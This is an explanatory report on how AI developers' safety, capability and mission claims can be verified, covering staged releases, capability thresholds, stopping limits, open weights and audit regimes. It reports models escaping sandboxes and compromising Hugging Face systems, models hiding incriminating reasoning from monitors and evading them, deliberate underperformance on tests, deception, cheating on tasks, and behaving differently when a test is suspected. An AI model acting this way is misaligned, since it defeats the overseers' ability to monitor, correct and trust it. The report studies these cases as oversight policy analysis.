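The committee asked whether the proof was what had been announced, much as biologists asked about the dire wolves. The proof fared better because physicists already agree on what a Yang–Mills theory is, and the committee could examine every line. The complaint about credit concerns presentation and does not affect the theorem's validity. It still matters for public understanding of AI, because readers who do not know how much a proof relies on earlier work may overestimate how much the model did alone.

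Some mathematicians object to the whole approach. After OpenAI released solutions to many open problems on 6 October, the Association for Human Mathematics complained in *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) that mathematicians had not asked for this work and that OpenAI had ignored an advisory group's request that companies not test advanced problems on their internal models. These objections concern who should set a field's priorities and give no reason to doubt computer-checked proofs.

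### Safety claims

A safety claim is usually a prediction that something will not happen, so good test results support it only if the model behaves the same way in use. In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In the company's tests, the model overstepped its limits far less often than Mythos 5. It also said that it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic acknowledged makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

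AISI found the same problem, reporting in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in nearly every case of one test, a pre-release version of the model considered that it might be under evaluation. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently when it doesn't. Suspicion alone does not prove that it will, since a model that also suspected tests in ordinary use would have no reason to change its behaviour. Testers need to know whether a model can tell a test from ordinary use, and whether it behaves differently when it can.

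Developers also rely on monitoring after release. Typically, a second AI model reviews an agent's actions and written reasoning and tries to stop the agent before it does harm. This works only if the reasoning is readable and reflects what the agent will do. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties monitoring depends on were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

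Rare failures would be difficult to find even if models never detected that they were being tested. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful once in 10,000 tasks. A developer that ran 1,000 realistic tests would have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failure. If customers then gave the model a million tasks a day, it would fail about 100 times a day. Developers can improve their chances of finding failures by testing the situations where they most expect them, but this depends on guessing those situations correctly.

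Outsiders can at least test public models. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. Some models rarely cheated, while others cheated in more than half of their runs. Gray Swan has a commercial interest in finding problems, and the scenarios do not cover everything people do with AI. But customers can use the results to choose between models, and a developer with a bad score can run its own tests in response.

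Such comparisons show which model behaved better in the scenarios tested, but they cannot show that its overall risk is low, because "low" has not been defined in measurable terms. A developer would have to state how often it expects a given kind of harm and what rate would make it withdraw the rating. Colossal has not stated such limits for its wolves either.

### Missions to benefit humanity

OpenAI's founders wrote in *Introducing OpenAI* (2015) that they wanted to advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". That freedom from financial pressure ended in 2019, when OpenAI created a for-profit arm to raise the money it needed for computing power. It is much harder to check whether OpenAI advanced AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, because that requires comparing its choices with others it did not make.

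OpenAI's *Charter* (2018) restated the company's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". Taken literally, leaving any group of people worse off would count against this, and few large technologies could pass such a test. The *Charter* also makes a more specific promise that OpenAI will stop competing with another project and help it if that project shares OpenAI's values and concern for safety and comes close to building such a system first. Outsiders could see whether OpenAI did so, but OpenAI would decide whether the rival shared its values, so it could keep competing without admitting that it had broken the promise.

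Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", and its success can't be fully judged for decades. Its argument for building such systems is easier to examine now. Anthropic argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the forefront. This argument would be weaker if Anthropic's models had pushed rivals to move faster and take less care, and stronger if rivals had copied its safety practices. METR found that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, which is awkward for the company because faster progress leaves everyone less time to prepare.

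Google DeepMind says its mission is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is one of the best examples of a public benefit from AI. The company has made more than 200 million of its predictions available for free, and two of its scientists shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. But AlphaFold is a specialised scientific tool, and its success is weak evidence of whether general-purpose models will do more good than harm.

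General-purpose models have produced measured benefits, but on a much smaller scale than the developers' missions imply. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared nearly 40,000 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians who had help from an OpenAI model made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those who did not. The study, in which OpenAI took part, did not show that patients recovered better. Todd noted that AI had not yet had a large effect on output or employment across whole economies. The developers' revenue shows that customers find AI useful, but it does not measure the benefits to people who don't pay or the harms AI causes.

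A company could make its mission testable by naming a group of people, an outcome, a date and a comparison. "Clinics that use our model will have fewer malaria deaths by 2028 than similar clinics that don't" is a claim that could turn out to be false. AI developers that report users and revenue as signs of progress leave out the outcome, much as Colossal's targets for the dire wolf project leave out the number of wild red wolves.

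### Which AI claims resemble the dire wolf

AI developers' claims about their missions are the ones that most closely resemble Colossal's dire wolf claim. Colossal produced healthy wolves with 20 gene edits and presented them as the reversal of an extinction. AI developers have made useful products and present them as steps towards a benefit for all humanity that nobody has measured. Both claims depend on words that the companies can interpret for themselves.

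An announcement of artificial general intelligence could resemble Colossal's de-extinction claims even more closely if the developer chose its own definition of the term, as Colossal did with "species". OpenAI's *Charter* offers some protection against this because it defines the term as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Even the best public model matches professionals on fewer than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

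Anyone can test public AI models, and many of the results have exceeded independent forecasts, so developers' claims about what these models can do are quite unlike Colossal's dire wolf claim. Their safety claims are more like Colossal's promise that no wolf will escape from a preserve whose location it keeps secret. The promise may well be sound, but the company holds most of the evidence, and if the promise is wrong, outsiders may not find out until a wolf escapes.

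## When to release an AI model and whether it can be withdrawn, 2019 to 2026

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any piece of text in a similar style. It published a version with 124 million weights but withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion, warning that people could use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate spam and abuse. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November.

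OpenAI and outside partners studied the model in the meantime. In *GPT-2: 1.5B Release* (2019), the company reported that readers rated the credibility of the full model's text 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version half its size. This suggested that releasing the full model would add little risk. A detection program identified about 95 per cent of the full model's text. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

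Critics accused OpenAI of hype. Anima Anandkumar, then Nvidia's director of machine learning research, wrote that the company was spreading fear and making it harder for scientists to reproduce its work. OpenAI had also let some reporters try the model before most researchers could, much as Colossal later did with its wolves. In August 2019, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full model, made with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI's nine-month delay therefore kept a model of that size from the public for only six months.

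GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, so the critics were right that OpenAI's warnings sounded too grave for that model. But OpenAI was also worried about later models, and fraudsters and propagandists now use AI in most of the ways the company listed. The delay had few downsides and produced some useful measurements. Nobody knows whether the staged release prevented any harm, because there is no way to tell what people would have done with the full model in February.

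In June 2020 OpenAI offered the next model, GPT-3, only as a hosted service. The company said that it could cut off harmful uses of a hosted model but not of published weights, and that the revenue would pay for research. Most leading developers have since kept their best models on their own servers for some mix of these reasons.

### Capability thresholds

Developers now tie release to what a model can do. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tests each new model for dangerous abilities and compares the results with two thresholds. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before releasing it. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The current version dates from April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most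 serious risks, but by August it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Developers sometimes simulate a whole attack to test whether a model has reached a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) gives the example of novices working through the main steps of a simulated biological attack, some with the model and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates is an estimate of how much the model would help a real attacker.

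Such tests are most informative when a model fails them. If novices do no better with the model than without it, the developer has some evidence that the risk is low, but if the model passes every test, the developer learns only that the risk is above a certain level. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that this is a growing problem, because companies justify releases partly by showing that the risk stays below some limit.

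On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had critical cyber capabilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It added tests and stopped internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. This was a precautionary reading of its own framework, since OpenAI acted without waiting for proof of the danger. Less than a month later, it confirmed that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and released it the same day with extra safeguards.

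A capability threshold differs from the limits in the IUCN's principles, which are limits on harm. Capability tests have the advantage that a developer can run them before anyone gets hurt. But a developer whose model crosses a capability threshold has to add safeguards and can then carry on if it judges them sufficient, whereas under the IUCN's principles the trial stops when harm to the animals exceeds the limit. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards are enough, the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decision.

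### Benefits and safer substitutes

The IUCN's task force wanted developers to show a positive benefit and to ask whether a living species could provide it at less risk. AI developers come closest to this when they compare a new model with the one it replaces. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of Astra reported that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Astra was also harder to trick into helping with harmful requests.

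These comparisons show that Astra behaved better than Sol in those tests, but not that customers needed it. Sol had not reached the Critical threshold and may have been a good substitute for customers who wanted letters drafted or spreadsheets checked. To meet the IUCN's condition, OpenAI would have had to identify what Astra could do that Sol could not, estimate what that was worth, and weigh it against Astra's new ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws.

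A general-purpose model has too many uses for one such comparison, but a developer can make a separate one for the model's dangerous abilities. OpenAI did something like this when it limited Astra's strongest cybersecurity functions to a small group of trusted testers, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). People who defend computer networks have a good use for these functions, and most other customers can manage without them.

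### Confined trials

AI models can go through two kinds of confined trial. Before release, developers run a model in a sandbox, a set of computers meant to be isolated from everything else. They may then offer it to a few customers before releasing it to everyone.

In 2026, during one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, models broke out of their isolated test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, and that nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Making this kind of test more realistic also makes it more dangerous. Keepers who want to learn how far a herd of elephants would roam face the same difficulty, although an escaped elephant is easier to notice than an escaped model.

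In August OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. Its new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. But on 20 September a research model found a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses a program can look up, and escaped a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reported that the kill switch also failed. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

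OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the measures that followed. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, uses its strongest models to look for weaknesses in the containment, and reviews each model before it moves from research to use by staff and then to release. OpenAI had also begun to ask for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". Unlike an aircraft maker, which can draw on decades of crash data, an AI developer has to argue about abilities that its next model may be the first to have.

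The second kind of trial, a limited release, has become much shorter since GPT-2. OpenAI released Astra first to selected organisations and promised it to paying customers and software developers "in the coming days". According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), the purpose was to let businesses fix their vulnerabilities first. A few days is enough to find a serious flaw and perhaps repair it, but many organisations take weeks to install an update. Harms that build up slowly, such as dependence on the model, take far longer than a few days to discover.

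Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's test results. OpenAI warned in the note that observing no failures in its trials does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

### Stopping limits

Developers promise in advance to stop work under some conditions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards are ready. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework contained such a commitment for the Critical threshold, and that the August pause was the first time the company had paused any development for safety reasons.

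OpenAI's pause counts in favour of advance limits, because the company paused despite the expense. But it was rewriting the framework just as its models reached the highest threshold. It had a fair reason, since much of the text dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. Still, the IUCN's task force wanted limits fixed before a trial, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is updating a limit or loosening it.

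The most precise limits apply to single computing jobs. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* described a rule from August under which OpenAI halts a flagged process unless someone clears the alert within 30 minutes. An auditor could check that time limit. No developer has published a comparable threshold for withdrawing a released model, such as a number of successful cyberattacks carried out with its help.

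In September OpenAI stopped a release that no published limit required it to stop. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Associated Press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had also been more deceptive in tests.

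The announcement was well timed for publicity, coming a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Even so, holding back a finished product loses a company sales and shows its rivals that something went wrong, so it is better evidence of caution than a mission statement. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Because the company had never published its bar for release, customers could not judge how close either model came to meeting it.

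### A common limit for all developers

In late November 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers adopt limits together. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wanted companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability at each stage. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a way to measure this. Each developer would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a particular milestone.

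The proposal ties the delay to something people can learn, which the IUCN's moratorium motion mostly failed to do. But the field may be moving away from the milestone. OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than Sol because Astra controlled its written reasoning better and was less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

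Pachocki's measure is pretraining loss. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. If it gives probability p₁ to the piece that actually comes first, p₂ to the second and so on, its loss over N pieces is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and its perplexity is e^L. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among eight equally likely pieces. Lower is better. The measure has kept falling as models improved, whereas models have reached the top of many other tests.

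Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published the same figures for Anthropic. But he had three objections to a limit based on loss.

Loss does not measure what a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, where it practises tasks such as writing code and is rewarded for good results. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 gives his figures in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

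Developers could also cheat easily by changing the training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. A limit on the first stage would encourage companies to put more effort into the second, where Kaplan sees a greater risk that models learn unintended behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan also pointed out that developers held at a limit could spend the time finding better ways to train models (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

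The first objection rules out loss as the only measure, but Pachocki had proposed using it with other measurements. The second objection is harder to address. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that scores already vary with the training data and with how a model divides text into pieces. Outsiders could reduce this problem by testing every model on the same secret text and dividing the loss by the number of characters, but that would not catch a developer that deliberately made its model worse at prediction without making it worse at anything else.

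Kaplan would also track what finished models can do, how well they evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. These measures are closer to the dangers people worry about, but they can also be manipulated. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to, could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught. The model itself might therefore cheat on a capability limit, as a company could on a loss limit. A developer would probably need both kinds of measure, since it is difficult to falsify several at once consistently.

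### Withdrawing a hosted model

A developer can withdraw a hosted model far more quickly and easily than a wildlife agency can recapture a herd it has released. In April 2025, OpenAI began to withdraw an update to GPT-4o three days after releasing it, because the updated model flattered users and encouraged rash decisions.

Customers can make it difficult to withdraw a model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. Many had used the model for more than a year and grown attached to it. A company trying to withdraw a model that hospitals or banks relied on would meet more serious resistance, and cutting them off might do damage. Before releasing a model, a developer could plan to keep an older one available for such customers.

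OpenAI has also built a way to stop models that are still in research. Its central halt system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, and in November it introduced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads. This is a great improvement on a kill switch that failed. But an agent that makes ten requests a second could still make 350 in those 35 seconds, in addition to any it made before someone gave the order.

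Some effects, such as the theft of data, also remain after a company withdraws the model. Rivals may already have used the model's answers to train their own, a technique called distillation, so some of its abilities can persist the way a released animal's genes do. Thieves might also copy the weights, which is one reason OpenAI now encrypts saved copies of Astra. A hosted release is therefore close to the reversible case in the waiting example, but only for harms that end when access does.

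### Open weights

None of these measures works once a developer has published the weights. Anyone can copy them, run them without monitoring, and retrain the model to undo its safety training. In July 2025, when Altman delayed OpenAI's first open-weight language model since GPT-2, he wrote that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", as Samaa TV reported in *OpenAI shocks developers with surprise delay of open model*.

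There is a strong case for publishing model weights despite the risks. Hospitals and governments can run an open model on their own computers without sending confidential data to a company, and researchers can examine its internal workings. The permanence of published weights makes them dangerous, but it also means that a business building on an open model need not fear that the supplier will withdraw it or raise the price. Interconnects describes the "incredible cost-reductions" that follow once an open model can do a given task. Open weights also prevent a few companies from controlling who may use a powerful technology.

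A developer cannot correct an open release, so it has to find out beforehand what the worst users could do with the model. OpenAI tried this before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Eric Wallace and colleagues, describes how they trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might. The resulting model still performed worse than o3, a hosted model that had not reached the High threshold. This is the right kind of test for an irreversible release, but it can only cover the methods known at the time, and attackers can apply better methods to the same weights for years.

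The risk added by an open release also depends on what is already available. Criminals gain little from a model no better than existing open ones, but the first open model to cross a dangerous threshold gives them a new capability that nobody can withdraw. A rule for open weights could therefore focus on the few releases that are more capable than any existing open model.

The best open-weight models are close behind the best hosted ones. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public hosted models on 3 December. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months since January on its own index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows that the gap has narrowed from nearly 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months.

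These figures may understate how far open models lag. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, perhaps because developers tune their models to questions they can see. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

The lag before open models match hosted ones limits what any exit strategy can achieve. Suppose a developer releases a hosted model, takes two months to discover that criminals are using it to break into hospital computers, and withdraws it. If the lag is three months, an open model with similar abilities appears a month later, but if it is seven months, the hospitals have five months to repair their systems. OpenAI calls the time before dangerous abilities spread a "defender's window", and withdrawal is useful mainly because it lengthens that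 window.

Even then, defenders have to move quickly, because a published fix can help attackers who have a capable open model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment in which GLM 5.3, an open model, turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks after Mozilla had published the fixes but before users received the update.

Withdrawing a model works better against a fault in that model than against an ability that many models will soon share. If a hosted model deceives its users or deletes their files, the developer can stop this by removing the model, unless other models behave the same way.

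### Consent

The IUCN's principles require prior informed consent from communities near a release. The nearest AI practice is to invite outsiders to test a model. Before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 external testers from 29 countries, who spoke 45 languages between them, according to OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. These testers could warn the company about problems its own staff would miss, but they could not refuse the release, and nobody had chosen them to represent their countries.

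Customers consent in a limited sense when they decide to use a model. Large customers can refuse publicly, as the Pentagon did when it upheld its ban on Anthropic's Mythos in September 2026. But the Pentagon can only decide what its own staff use, and it cannot opt out of attacks by other people who use Mythos. Similarly, a reindeer herder could not opt out of living near a neighbour's mammoths.

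No company could obtain the consent of everyone its models affect, so requiring it would amount to a ban. Smaller groups are easier to identify. Hugging Face never agreed to take part in a cybersecurity test, but a developer could arrange such tests in advance with the companies whose systems a leak is most likely to reach. A developer could also give the maintainers of widely used software a fixed period to use a new model before release, and the right to ask for more time if they find flaws they cannot fix by the deadline.

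### Waiting when a rival may not

Developers often reply to all such conditions that a less careful rival will release a similar model anyway. The waiting example can be extended to test this. In its permanent case, releasing now is worth 2 and waiting for research is worth 5.4. Now suppose that a rival releases an equivalent model with probability q during the wait. The rival has not done the research, so its release still has a 0.6 chance of going well, and the delay has reduced the gain from 10 to 9. Its release is therefore worth 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 10 = 1.4 to the world as a whole, and the value of waiting becomes

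(1 − q) × 5.4 + q × 1.4 = 5.4 − 4q

This is more than 2 as long as q is below 0.85, so a developer would have to be at least 85 per cent sure that a rival would go ahead for that to be a good reason to release first.

The threshold falls if the rival is more reckless. If the rival's release has only an even chance of going well, its expected value is 0.5 × 9 − 0.5 × 10 = −0.5, and waiting is better only while q is below about 0.58.

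| Chance that a rival releases (q) | Value of waiting, equally careful rival | Value of waiting, reckless rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 0.25 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 2.45 |
| 0.85 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1.4 | −0.5 |

These values rest on the generous assumption that the rival's release won't matter if a careful developer releases first, for example because the careful developer takes the rival's customers. In practice the rival may release its model too, and going first would then prevent none of the damage that model does. Anyone who cites a reckless rival as a reason to hurry has to explain how releasing first would stop that rival.

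The number of rivals matters too. If four companies each have an independent 38 per cent chance of releasing, the chance that at least one does is about 85 per cent, even though each will probably wait. An agreement that cut each company's chance to 10 per cent would lower that chance, q, to about 0.34 and raise the value of waiting to 4. This is the best argument for common limits, because every company could then be cautious without having to trust that the others would be too.

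Developers are finding it difficult to agree. In September 2026 Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A slower pace may also have suited OpenAI commercially, because it was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Anthropic had responded to the August pause by saying that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that would make one necessary. By October the industry had discussed at least three proposals, according to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, which expressed doubt that the developers could agree on any of them.

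An agreement among the leading American companies would also leave out the Chinese developers of the best open models. If those developers continued at their current pace while the American companies paused, they could match today's best public models in about three months and then release the weights of a more advanced model, which nobody could withdraw. A pause longer than that would also need their consent, or some way to keep them from catching up.

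## Outside checks on AI developers, 2023 to 2026

AI developers write their own release limits, and until January 2026 no US law required them to have any or to follow the ones they had. Governments first asked companies for promises, and then California and the European Union made some of them mandatory. Colossal's history suggests checking, for each arrangement, whether outsiders can see the evidence and whether anyone can act on it.

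### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. They promised, among other things, to have outsiders test their models before release, to protect unreleased weights from theft, and to report publicly what their models could and could not do. Nine more companies joined later. Nobody was appointed to check whether the companies kept the commitments, and there was no penalty for breaking them.

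Jennifer Wang and colleagues graded all 16 companies that had made the commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), using only what the companies had disclosed. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero. A company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it would also have scored zero, so the study measures disclosure better than conduct. But the public had no other way to know whether the companies had kept their promise to protect model weights.

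At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. Each company was to define the level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Four more companies signed later. Only three developers had published such a policy before the summit, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve. The voluntary promises therefore changed many companies' written policies, though eight of the 20 signatories had still published no policy that METR counted.

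Federal policy became less demanding. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that on 2 June 2026 he introduced a voluntary review of models before release. The National Security Agency has a central role in the review, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026).

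### What California and the EU require

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, applies most of its duties to developers that have trained a very large model and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks and any part outside evaluators played. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

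SB 53 doesn't provide for an inspector. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presented the July 2025 draft, which included yearly outside audits from 2030, as applying the principle "trust, but verify". Legislators removed the audits before passing the bill. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that legislators had weakened the bill after lobbying by the tech industry.

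Without inspectors, California depends heavily on employees who come forward. Late amendments to SB 53 also narrowed whistleblower protections, as Winshell (2025) described in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who discovers a danger while doing other work must rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report lawbreaking.

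The first serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. It exposed another gap, because SB 53 did not cover the incident, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Most of the law's definitions of a critical incident require death, injury or a catastrophe, and the break-in physically hurt nobody. Attorney General Rob Bonta still opened a formal investigation. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced that he had served the subpoena on 29 September. Bonta could therefore use his general powers to demand evidence that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report.

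Like California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reports. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws. California has since adopted separate laws on independent audits and assessments of AI. The governor's office calls them the first such standards in the country, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

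The EU's AI Act gives a regulator much more power. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes how developers can meet these duties. Companies that sign it send the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a risk report on each model, and normally have independent evaluators test the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

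Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model.

| Arrangement | What companies disclose | Who verifies it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Models' abilities and limits, to the public | Nobody | None |
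| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Safety frameworks, to the public | Nobody | None |
| SB 53, 2026 | Frameworks and model reports to the public, critical incidents to the state | The Attorney General, if he investigates | $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act and code | Frameworks, risk reports and serious incidents, mostly to the AI Office | The AI Office, which can test models | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
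| White House accord, 2026 | Audit findings, to a committee of the company's board | An auditor the company hires | None |

Europe's penalties can be far larger than California's. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $100 billion a year, so California's $1 million penalty is roughly five minutes of their combined revenue. The European maximum for a company with a turnover of €40 billion would be €1.2 billion. California's system is more open, because anyone can read the frameworks and model reports, whereas most of what the AI Office receives stays confidential.

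### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of checks. A company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator assesses it again. An independent committee of the board receives the reports from all three layers and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

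The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord only "a start".

The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it "will aim" to have the board committee meet.

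The companies will hire auditors a month before they must have the standards that the auditors are supposed to check. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, so a company could meet every deadline without a completed audit.

### Who picks the auditors and what they may see

The accord lets each company choose its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the signatories did not define who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could help design a company's controls and then approve them, or accept a scope too narrow to cover the main risks. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but her criticism is easy to confirm from the accord's terms.

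Companies also pay the accountants who audit their finances, but those accountants face oversight and restrictions that have no equivalent for AI auditors. After the Enron scandal, Congress created a public board to inspect firms that audit listed companies and barred those firms from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

An experiment in India gives some idea of how much an auditor's independence matters. Esther Duflo and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), studied factories in Gujarat that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others repeat some measurements. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. An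 AI audit requires more judgement than measuring smoke, which probably gives a dependent auditor more room to be lenient.

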